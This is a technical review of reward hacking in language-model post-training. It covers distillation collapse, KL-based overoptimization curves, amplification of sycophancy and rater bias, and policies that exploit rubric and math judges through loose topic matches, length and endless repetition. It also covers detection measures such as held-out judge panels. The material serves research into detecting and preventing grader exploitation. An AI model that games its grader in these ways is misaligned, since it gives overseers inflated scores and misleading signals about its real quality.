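If the teacher is a reward model, one can check which responses it favours before training. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for one pair of models that works well and one that fails. In the successful pair, the teacher is JustRL-1.5B, which its developers made by applying reinforcement learning to the same model that serves as the student. In the failing pair, Qwen3-4B teaches Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model with no instruction training. The table shows their results on three years of AIME problems.

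| Model | Correct | Hit the length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Copying can't explain why the failing student hits the limit 47 times as often as its teacher, or why it repeats itself badly in more than a third of its answers, which the teacher never did.

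Cui and colleagues then sorted the untrained students' responses into ten groups by the average advantage the teacher gave them. For the successful pair, responses in the higher groups were shorter and more often correct. For the failing pair, responses in the top group were almost never correct, and they were the longest and most repetitive. The lack of correct answers means little by itself, since the untrained student got almost nothing right on AIME, but the length and repetition are better evidence that the teacher favored bad responses before the first update. Training then pushed the student toward such responses.

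Judged by base rate, though, this is closer to amplifying an existing behaviour than to discovering a new one. The untrained student already hit the limit in 4.1 per cent of its answers, almost the same base rate as the medical model's, so keeping the best of about 122 samples could have had the same effect. Cui and colleagues also point out that the untrained student assigned high probability to the trained student's responses, and conclude that it could already produce them. That measurement has the same weakness as the teacher's score, because almost any language model can easily predict a long loop.

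When training succeeded, it made correct answers more frequent, just as it had made endless ones more frequent in the other pair. The researchers drew up to 1,024 responses per problem from the JustRL student's starting model, checked solutions by hand, and found no problem that only the distilled student could solve.

To test the explanation, they kept the Qwen3-4B teacher but left every response that reached the length limit out of the update. The student began to degenerate but recovered, and it averaged 13.2 per cent over four competition benchmarks, compared with 10.2 without this change. A student first fine-tuned on worked answers did not degenerate and averaged 16.4 per cent, although it was also better to begin with. All three runs used the same teacher, so the outcome depended on which responses it scored.

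The signal can also improve steadily while accuracy falls. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two forms of this. In some runs, responses grew until they hit the length limit without reaching a final answer. In another, the student late in training wrote only a stock opening such as "We are given the problem" and stopped. The average advantage per token rose in both cases.

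They explain the first form as dilution. If the first T₀ tokens of a response have a total advantage A, and the student then adds filler up to a length T, the average becomes

$$\bar a = \frac{A}{T} + \frac{T - T_0}{T}\,\bar a_{\text{filler}}$$

If a response contains 500 tokens of bad reasoning scored at −0.4 each, its average is −0.4. Adding 7,500 tokens of filler scored at zero raises the average to −0.025. This shows why the average is a poor measure of progress, but it's less clear that it explains why the model produces filler. The update in the paper uses each token's own advantage, so raising the average doesn't reinforce the filler tokens. If longer responses get less weight per token, filler can weaken the penalty on the bad tokens, but something else has to make the filler likely.

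The same paper proposes a useful test of a teacher, *informativeness*, which is the average log-ratio on the student's correct answers minus the average on its incorrect ones. It was negative throughout for the strongest of four teachers, a Qwen3-4B model trained further with reinforcement learning. That teacher's student stayed near 2 per cent on AIME 2025, though the results table gives 13.5 per cent for what seems to be the same teacher and student. Limiting extreme log-ratios helped somewhat. With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 28.1 to 28.6 with a hard limit and to 30.4 with a logarithmic one.

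### A rival explanation: different tokens for stopping

Responses may also grow because training teaches the student not to stop. A language model ends its text with a special token, which may differ between base and chat models. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the pair of models that failed for Cui and colleagues, though on other training prompts. Qwen3-1.7B-Base stops with a token that marks the end of a document, while Qwen3-4B usually uses one that marks the end of a chat turn.

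Suppose the student has finished its response and gives its own stop token, the document token, a probability of 0.8. The teacher would also stop here, but it gives the chat token a probability of 0.95 and the document token 0.001. The student's token then gets an advantage of ln(0.001/0.8), or −6.7, so training strongly discourages the student from stopping at the right place. The student can't easily learn to use the chat token instead, because it gives that token a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ and so almost never produces it. In the actual run, the student's probability of its own stop token at the end of a response fell from roughly 0.8 to almost zero, and many responses that already contained a correct answer continued to the length limit.

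Letting either token end a response during generation made no difference, but adding up the probabilities of all stop tokens and scoring them as one action worked. In the example, the teacher's total is 0.951 and the student's is about 0.8, so the advantage becomes +0.17. With this change, response lengths stayed much closer to the teacher's. It also helped with Llama and Gemma models. The two Gemma models have the same declared stop tokens but differ in which one they use.

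This error in the grader is the opposite of the kind that gets exploited, because the teacher underrates a common and correct output and the student learns not to produce it. The error also weakens the contrast between Cui and colleagues' two teacher-student pairs. The JustRL teacher was trained from the same model its student starts from and probably ends its responses in the same way, so the pairs may differ in their stop tokens as well as in how well the teacher judges.

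The stop-token mismatch doesn't seem to explain everything. Yang and colleagues found that responses in one K2-Horizon run grew longer again late in training, even with the stop tokens aligned. Ignoring capped responses helped Cui and colleagues' student, even though the mismatch should still have discouraged the stop tokens that ended the remaining responses. Fu and colleagues raised the average mathematics score from 36.4 to 40.7 by leaving mismatched special tokens out of the update, but their main method, which compares several likely tokens at each position, reached 41.7 without that step.

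The two explanations may well describe successive stages of the same failure. A student that can't stop soon runs out of useful things to write and repeats itself. Inside the loop, the student and teacher agree almost perfectly, so the teacher does little to correct the repetition. Yu and colleagues' failing pair had the same base student and a larger Qwen3 teacher, so the stop-token problem probably affected their loops too. Rerunning their experiment with aligned stop tokens would show how many of the loops remain.

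### Why fresh data prevented one failure and not the other

These results seem to contradict those of Tiapkin and colleagues, whose student models did not get worse when they trained on their own outputs. But the experiments differ in several ways that probably matter.

One difference is the training signal. In Tiapkin and colleagues' main runs, the student compared its whole next-token distribution with the teacher's and minimized the forward KL. If the teacher gives a token probability 0.95 and the student gives it 10⁻¹¹, that loss pushes the token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) up by about 0.95. The reverse KL scales its push by the student's probability, so the push is only roughly 10⁻¹⁰. The 2026 experiments used the reverse KL and mostly estimated it from the single token the student had written, so a missing stop token had almost no chance of coming back.

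The starting points also differ. Tiapkin and colleagues' teacher and student had both just trained on the same oracle's answers, so they presumably wrote and ended their answers in similar ways. The fine-tuned student that avoided degeneration in *Gains and Collapse* started similarly. Yu and colleagues likewise found that on-policy distillation raised average accuracy from 37.1 to 45.7 per cent for the closely related JustRL pair, but left it at 6.9 per cent for a Qwen3-8B teacher and a base student. A one-sentence news summary also leaves little room for a loop, while a mathematics response may run to many thousands of tokens. No one has varied all these factors separately, so we can't say which matters most.

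Fresh data stops the student from fitting the same texts again and again, but it doesn't solve the problem the 2026 papers found. The teacher is still no better at judging text it would never have written.

Distillation can therefore turn into exploitation only if the student's own outputs determine which text the teacher is queried on. A student trained on fixed teacher text can inherit the teacher's habits or overfit, but the teacher's errors on strange text never affect it. In on-policy distillation, every update changes the text the teacher is queried on next, so text that the teacher misjudges can become more common. This makes exploitation possible but not inevitable, as the JustRL student and Tiapkin and colleagues' students show. On-policy distillation may even spare the student some bad habits, as it seems to have done with self-praise in *OPD Before RL*.

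## What KL distance and optimization strength reveal

For a given grader and training method, a policy's KL divergence from its base policy predicts fairly well when quality will start to fall. It is much less useful for finding out whether inheritance or exploitation is the cause, although one might expect exploitation to take the policy further from its base.

### How the gold score rises and falls

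Gao and colleagues first made this measurement. Human ratings of so many outputs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

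Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold score followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Gao and colleagues fitted α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises and β how soon it turns down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where d is the square root of the KL distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 6.25 nats and falls back to its starting value by 25 nats.

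The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried either fit the data worse or extrapolated worse.

The curves show averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can look different. In one example, a proxy with 12 million parameters graded answers to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one it scored highest was a sponge. Of 100, it was a tornado, with almost four times the sponge's proxy score but a gold score well below zero. Of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge, so the gold model's scores are imperfect too.

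Larger proxies allowed higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every size, while β fell as the proxy grew. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

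Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early: the policy stopped sooner along the same curve of gold score against KL. At a given KL, the penalty raised the *proxy* score. This makes sense because the penalty favours changes that raise the proxy score most per nat, and those changes may not improve the answers. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies with GRPO against language-model judges and left out the KL penalty because it did not improve performance.

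### Whether the curves separate the two routes

Gao and colleagues tentatively connect the terms of their curves to Goodhart's law. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the difference between its slope and α as regressional Goodhart, the ordinary loss from selecting on a noisy score. They attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when the policy's answers no longer resemble those the proxy was trained on.

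If this is right, retraining the grader during the run should help with only one of the two problems. Suppose the developer collects new labels and trains a new grader k times, at equal distances along the way. Assuming that the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

The gain is proportional to β, so retraining reduces the extremal loss but leaves the regressional loss unchanged. The paper does not test this prediction, and it must fail for very large k because it has no upper limit.

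The experiment doesn't support reading α as a measure of inheritance and β as a measure of exploitation, because the proxies learned from the gold model's labels and probably share many of its biases. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy will too, and a policy that writes increasingly long answers will appear to improve on both scores. The gap between the scores shows only the errors that the proxy makes and the gold model doesn't. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that mismatch may be most of the problem for a developer worried about an inherited preference.

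### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain in quality is at most

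$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit comes from the KL distance. Raising the average of a normal distribution by δ requires a distance of at least δ²/2σ² nats, so a policy within K nats can raise it by at most σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the labels contain no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses, which for normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the average. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy can come within a constant factor of the bound if the comparisons are well chosen.

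A developer should therefore increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the amount of data. If p is 0.01, 300,000 comparisons support about 8.7 nats, and ten times as many support only 2.3 nats more. A budget larger than the data support can't improve the best achievable result, and it gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the grader's errors.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons that it had labelled. For each proxy, they sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the value of n at which the gold score peaked. A straight line in √(ln M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks when the labels were exact, and about 95 to 96 per cent when random noise had changed a third of them.

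The results clearly rule out peaks that grow in proportion to M or √M, which explained 57 and 80 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy. They distinguish less well between √(ln M) and ln M. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent and ln M explained 99.0, but ln M did slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fitted better when the labels were exact.

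The experiments test only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the ideal result of training under a KL penalty. Aouad and colleagues leave actual policy training to future work. This limits what the experiments can show about rare outputs, because a one-in-a-million output would appear among 8,192 samples for only about one prompt in 120. The formula also gives a ceiling on the gain. In the underlying model, responses outside the data are of average quality, so optimizing toward them wastes effort but doesn't make the policy worse than it was. The model therefore excludes outputs that are much worse than average but that the grader scores highly.

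### What a KL penalty does to a biased score

The ideal result of penalized training has a simple form, which Buck used in his reply to davidad. Let λ be the strength of the penalty, to keep it apart from the β in the curves above. For any two outputs y₁ and y₂, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2)}{\lambda}\right)$$

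A score advantage of Δ thus multiplies an output's odds relative to another output by exp(Δ/λ). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this ratio to explain reward hacking. If two outputs start out equally likely and the grader wrongly scores the worse one higher, the optimal policy produces the worse one more often.

The formula applies equally to common traits and rare errors. Suppose answers with some trait score b higher than otherwise identical answers. Raising the trait from 30 to 90 per cent of answers means multiplying its odds by 21, which requires b to be about 3λ. Raising a one-in-a-million output to 90 per cent means multiplying its odds by about nine million, which requires b to be about 16λ. The output is 300,000 times rarer than the trait but needs only about five times the score advantage. In best-of-n, it would need hundreds of thousands of times as many samples.

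*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this formula to a small bias. It hypothesizes that people who label answers under sustained stress may prefer emotionally validating ones. If a fifth of the labels come from people under such stress, and the stress raises their chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points, an even choice becomes 53 to 47 on average. In the usual model of preferences, the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. A reward model that fits the labels therefore scores the validating answer higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12.

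At λ = 0.1, this advantage multiplies the odds by 3.3, so two equally likely answers become 77 to 23, and at λ = 0.05 they become 92 to 8. The trained policy can therefore show a preference far more strongly than the raters did. Hiring more raters would not help if they all work under the same conditions, because the average shift would stay the same. These numbers are illustrative, and the size of any such shift in real preference data is unknown. The same arithmetic applies to a language-model judge that slightly prefers long answers.

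Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive what the formula implies for a whole category of answers. Their example is sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. If the base rate of agreement is p, its share of answers changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(s/λ) over agreeing and other answers from the base policy, and Z is the average over all answers. When the penalty is strong, the sign depends only on which group has the higher average score. This is inheritance by selection, and the factor p(1 − p) means that it hardly affects traits the base policy almost never shows.

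When the penalty is weak, a few very high scores can dominate the average m₁. Shapira and colleagues show that this can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose agreeing answers usually score 0.1 less than the others, but one in 10,000 of them scores 1 point more. At λ = 1, the optimal policy agrees less often than the base policy. With the same grader and base policy, it agrees more often once λ falls below about 0.115, and the entire increase comes from the rare high-scoring answers. A developer who finds less sycophancy after light training could therefore still find more after stronger training.

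### Two ways to spend the same KL

The KL divergence also has a minimum for any given change in how often a trait appears. Moving its share from p to q costs at least

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

nats. The policy pays exactly this much if it changes nothing else, so that answers with the trait keep their relative probabilities, as do answers without it. The table compares a trait that 30 per cent of answers already show with a strange output that the base policy writes once in a million answers.

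| Change in the policy | Lowest possible KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| Common trait from 30% to 90% | 0.79 |
| Common trait from 30% to 100% | 1.20 |
| Rare output from 0.0001% to 1% | 0.08 |
| Rare output from 0.0001% to 7.7% | 0.79 |
| Rare output from 0.0001% to 27% | 3.17 |
| Rare output from 0.0001% to 100% | 13.8 |

Producing the rare output in every answer takes about 17 times as many nats as raising the common trait to 90 per cent, so KL distinguishes exploitation from amplification at this extreme. But a policy can do harm without producing the rare output every time. With the 0.79 nats needed to raise the common trait to 90 per cent, it could instead produce the rare output in one answer out of 13.

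Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.17 nats. At that divergence, a policy whose probabilities can change in any way could write the strange output 27 per cent of the time, over 4,000 times as often as best-of-64 can. This is possible because KL divergence is an average over the policy's outputs, so one output can become much more likely while the others change little, whereas best-of-n can make each output at most n times as likely.

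A developer could in principle keep the strange output below 1 per cent of answers with a KL limit alone, but the limit would have to be 0.08 nats. Under that limit, a useful trait that starts at 30 per cent could reach only about 49 per cent. The limit would also do little against inherited preferences, because common traits take the least KL distance to change, which fits Rafailov and colleagues' results on length.

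These are limits on what a policy *could* do at a given KL. Reinforcement learning still has to find an output that exploits the grader, so in practice the lack of a training path to one may prevent exploitation more than the KL distance does.

### When almost no KL is enough

If a grader's scores have no upper limit, a policy can raise its score greatly while barely departing from the base policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for *heavy-tailed* errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. For any such distribution of scores, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. Its answers may be no better than the base policy's.

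The construction takes all outputs that score above some high threshold t and raises their combined probability to 1/t, which raises the average score by about one point or more. Suppose the chance that an ordinary output scores above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. The KL distance is then about 0.013 nats at t = 1,000 and about 0.00003 at t = 1,000,000. The overrated outputs become rarer as t grows, but each raises the average so much more that the policy can produce them less often. If the chance is e⁻ᵗ instead, which isn't heavy-tailed, the KL distance stays near 1 nat however high the threshold is.

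The result therefore depends on how real graders' errors are distributed. Kwa and colleagues had Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, score 16,000 short responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. The evidence from random token sequences was less clear. When they searched directly for high-scoring text, the best sequence they found scored about 1.9 points above the average response, but the Llama model gave it a log-probability of −1,340. A model that wrote this sequence 1 per cent of the time would be at a KL distance of 13.35 nats from the Llama model, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. A KL penalty would easily prevent that exploit. The researchers don't rule out that a better search could find worse ones.

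A scale from one to ten rules out heavy-tailed errors, but it doesn't change the table above. An output that scores ten and deserves two can still make up a quarter of the answers at a KL distance of 3.17 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the quality of the optimal policy without limit if the errors are independent of quality and not heavy-tailed, and quality itself has no upper limit. This seems to conflict with the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that real errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, errors occur only on answers of middling quality, so good answers are scored accurately but middling ones occasionally score far too high. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large errors, so strong selection brings the average quality back to where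 it started. The gold score can therefore fall even when the grader's errors follow a normal distribution.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises a different problem, with the base policy. A model that learned by predicting people can't rule out actions that those people would never take, especially in situations unlike its training data. It gives these actions some probability, which reinforcement learning can increase. In an extreme case, suppose a trusted person never takes some action, while the base policy takes it with a tiny probability. A trained policy identical to the base policy then has zero KL divergence from the base policy but infinite KL divergence from the person.

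Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis. Once an unprecedented event has occurred, some policy achieves nearly the maximum reward while its total KL divergence from the predictor stays below a bound. The bound depends mostly on the length of the shortest computer program that can describe the event and the reward, and it doesn't grow as the policy keeps acting. Cohen and colleagues say current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. They trained a language model with a KL penalty toward Mixtral-8x7B and describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic.

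### Why a large KL proves little

The opposite inference also fails, because the KL divergence of a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token is hardly noticeable, but over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10 nats.

Suppose the base policy is equally likely to write "cannot" or "can't", and training makes it always write "can't". Each such choice adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL. Twenty independent choices of this kind in an answer add 13.9 nats, slightly more than always producing the one-in-a-million output would. Nobody would call the result exploitation, and the choice of word need not affect the grader's score. Gao and colleagues make the general point that some changes to a policy raise its KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, while small, well-aimed changes can alter its behaviour substantially and add very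 little KL.

It's possible to be more precise about what a given trait contributes. The total divergence equals the cost of the change in the trait's frequency plus the average divergence within each group, that is, among answers with the trait and among answers without it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = D_{\text{trait}} + \sum_{g} \pi(g)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid g)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid g)\big)$$

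In the medical example, the rise from 4.2 to 97 per cent of answers at the cap accounts for 2.9 nats, which is the minimum possible total. If the measured total were close to that, the trained model's long answers would look much like the long answers it wrote before training, which would be good evidence that training had only made them more frequent. If the total were 40 nats, the other 37 would have to come from changes within the long answers and within the short ones. A total that large isn't informative about the trait, because those changes might be a new way of fooling the judge or only a different use of headings.

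### Steps, samples and nats

Researchers measure the strength of optimization in training steps, samples per prompt or nats of KL distance, and these units may not be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it, and they conclude that KL is an inadequate measure for comparing the two methods. At 10 nats, best-of-n may be well past its peak while reinforcement learning is still improving.

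In best-of-n, KL grows roughly with the logarithm of n, whereas in reinforcement learning without a penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Doubling d therefore takes about twice as many steps in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-n it means going from, for example, 64 samples per prompt to about 890,000.

Step counts aren't comparable between training runs either, because the effect of a step depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the limit on how much a single update can change the policy. Gao and colleagues found that this limit slowed the growth of KL and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why. Even with similar settings, the bias matters as much as the number of steps, as the wide spread of onsets in the CHERRL runs showed.

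The proxy score was a better scale than KL distance for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but it then reached a higher gold score. This scale works only when both methods use the same grader, since a one-point rise on one reward model may not be equivalent to a one-point rise on another.

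## What held-out judges reveal

Gao and colleagues could compare a proxy score with a gold score because they had trained the proxy on the gold model's labels. A developer who trains against a language-model judge has no gold model, but can use a stronger model as a held-out judge. The developer saves copies of the policy at regular intervals, has each copy answer the same prompts, and scores the answers with both judges. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the held-out judge's stalls or falls, the policy is learning something that only the training judge rewards.

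Comparing only the first and last copies of the model can hide a late decline. In one medical run, a held-out panel's score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250, then fell to 0.360 at step 450 as the answers got slightly worse. A gap between the judges at the end may also have existed from the start, because a lenient judge overrates the untrained model's answers too.

### A panel of three judges

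That run comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and on science questions, once with gpt-4o-mini as the training judge and once with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that the judge marked as met. Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts, and three held-out judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers. All the judges used the same rubrics and grading instructions, so any disagreement comes from the judges.

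To separate real improvement from the training judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues look at the criteria that the policy has only just begun to satisfy. For each criterion, let N be 1 if the training judge credits it at checkpoint t but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. Let J be 1 if all three panel members reject it at t. With w as the criterion's weight, the *exploitation rate* is

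$$E_t = \frac{\sum wNJ}{\sum wN}$$

Both sums cover every criterion for every test prompt. If the training judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40 per cent. A criterion does not count as rejected if even one panel member credits it, so the researchers regard the rate as a lower bound.

| Run | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training | Growth in answer length |
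|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, gpt-4o-mini | 82.9% | from 39% to 65% | 4.1 times |
| Science, gpt-4o-mini | 75.8% | from 63% to 75% | 2.4 times |
| Medical, gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 2.8 times |
| Science, gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend | 1.6 times |

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off, and by the end the panel rejected most of the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close together. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points under the weak judge, so the problem isn't confined to small policies. Each configuration had only one training run.

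The exploitation rate can rise without any increase in errors. Suppose the training judge wrongly credits 100 new criteria at every checkpoint, while the number of correct new credits falls from 156 to 54 as the easy improvements run out. The rate then rises from 39 to 65 per cent, as it did in the medical run. Even a policy that had stopped changing would gain and lose some credits between checkpoints because its sampled answers vary, and doubtful credits would probably change most often. This variation may explain part of the steady 15 to 28 per cent rate under the strong judge. In the weak-judge runs, however, the gap between the two total scores also grew, so wrongly credited criteria must have accumulated.

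An external benchmark confirmed the medical results. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper reports a loss of 25 per cent of the gain, but these scores give about 20 per cent.) The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450. Physicians wrote HealthBench's own rubrics, so the decline doesn't depend on the training rubrics, but the grader was another language model, GPT-4.1.

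### More of the same errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation of each error, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. In 36.0 per cent of cases, the judge had accepted part of a compound criterion, such as when an answer named a treatment but not the required risk. In 34.6 per cent, it had credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In 29.4 per cent, it had matched too loosely, often accepting an answer that was on the right topic but lacked the required claim.

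These proportions hardly changed during training. They were also nearly the same in both domains and with both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. This suggests that training produced more of the kinds of errors the judge already made, rather than new kinds.

That sounds like amplification, and the judge's record before training supports this reading. On the untrained policy's answers, gpt-4o-mini wrongly credited the criterion in 10.3 per cent of its medical judgments and 19.8 per cent of its science judgments, measured against the panel's majority. The judge already made these errors on ordinary answers, so the policy could benefit from them during training without producing strange outputs.

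But the categories describe the *judge's* mistakes, whereas amplification and exploitation are defined by what the *policy* writes. A vague paragraph and a page of empty headings can both earn credit through a loose match on topic. If training moved the policy from one to the other, the mix of errors would stay the same even though the outputs were new. The classification could hardly have detected this change, because GPT-5.4 was instructed to describe only the logical structure of each error and leave out the content. The errors were amplified, but their proportions alone can't show whether the answers that caused them were new. As with base rates, whether an answer counts as new depends on how finely one describes the outputs.

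In mathematics, a researcher can check the policy against true answers instead of a panel. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the school problems in GSM8K. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer, and its confidence that the solution was right became the reward. Wang set an acceptance threshold for each judge before training and then tracked F, the share of *wrong* answers that the judge accepted. The *fooled fraction* is

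$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

where F₀ is that share before training. This removes the judge's initial errors, whereas the exploitation rate removes only credits that the policy had already earned at the previous checkpoint.

With Qwen2.5-7B judging the larger policy, F rose from 22 to 54 per cent, which gives an h of about 0.41. With the much weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B judging the smaller policy, F rose from 45 to 99 per cent, and the policy's accuracy on new problems fell from 33 to 9 per cent. As in the rubric experiments, better judges were fooled less. Training on true answers instead, as a control for the judge's effect, raised accuracy by 5.4 points at the larger size and by 2.2 points, within the margin of error, at the smaller size.

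The accepted wrong answers in GSM8K look ordinary. In one, every step is correct until the policy adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. If the weaker judge accepts 45 per cent of the untrained policy's wrong answers, a set of eight will include at least one that it accepts 99 per cent of the time. Selection among existing outputs could therefore have produced the same acceptance rate, which makes amplification the simpler explanation here.

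Wang also shows that an early rise in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the policy has learned anything new. After 50 steps with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger. But when the policies always chose the most probable next token, accuracy changed by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, both within the margin of error. The policies had mostly learned to give their most probable answer more consistently. Training on true answers had the same effect at that stage. So when a proxy score and a gold score rise together at first, the policy may be doing little more than selecting among answers it could already give.

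### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

A panel of frontier models is expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no second judge. They put the rubric C into the policy's prompt, sample answers, and ask how probable the policy would have found the same answers without the rubric. The *self-internalization gap* is the average difference per token:

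$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\ln \pi(o \mid x) - \ln \pi(o \mid x, C)}{|o|}\right]$$

Here o is a sampled answer and |o| is its length in tokens. If the policy gives the answer's tokens an average log-probability of −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy already tends to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

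The policy can follow a rubric much better than it normally does. The panel gave the untrained medical policy 0.75 when the rubric was in its prompt and 0.25 when it wasn't. None of the trained medical policies that Mahmoud and colleagues tested under the weak judge reached 0.75 without the rubric. The gap therefore measures how far the policy's ordinary answers have moved towards a good target that hardly changes during training.

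Within each run, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Two smoothly rising curves will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. Under the weak judge, both peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter medical policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter one. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. The training judge's score did not indicate when to stop training. Stopping at its peak would have left the panel's score 0.45 to 1.81 points out of 100 below its own peak, compared with at most 0.13 points for stopping at the gap's peak.

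Longer answers could in principle close the gap too, since rubrics encourage them, but the weak-judge policies' answers grew longest and their gaps stopped closing. The measure also avoids the blind spots of a held-out judge, but not those of the rubric, because the target is whatever the policy writes when it tries to satisfy that rubric.

### A gold score that rises and then falls

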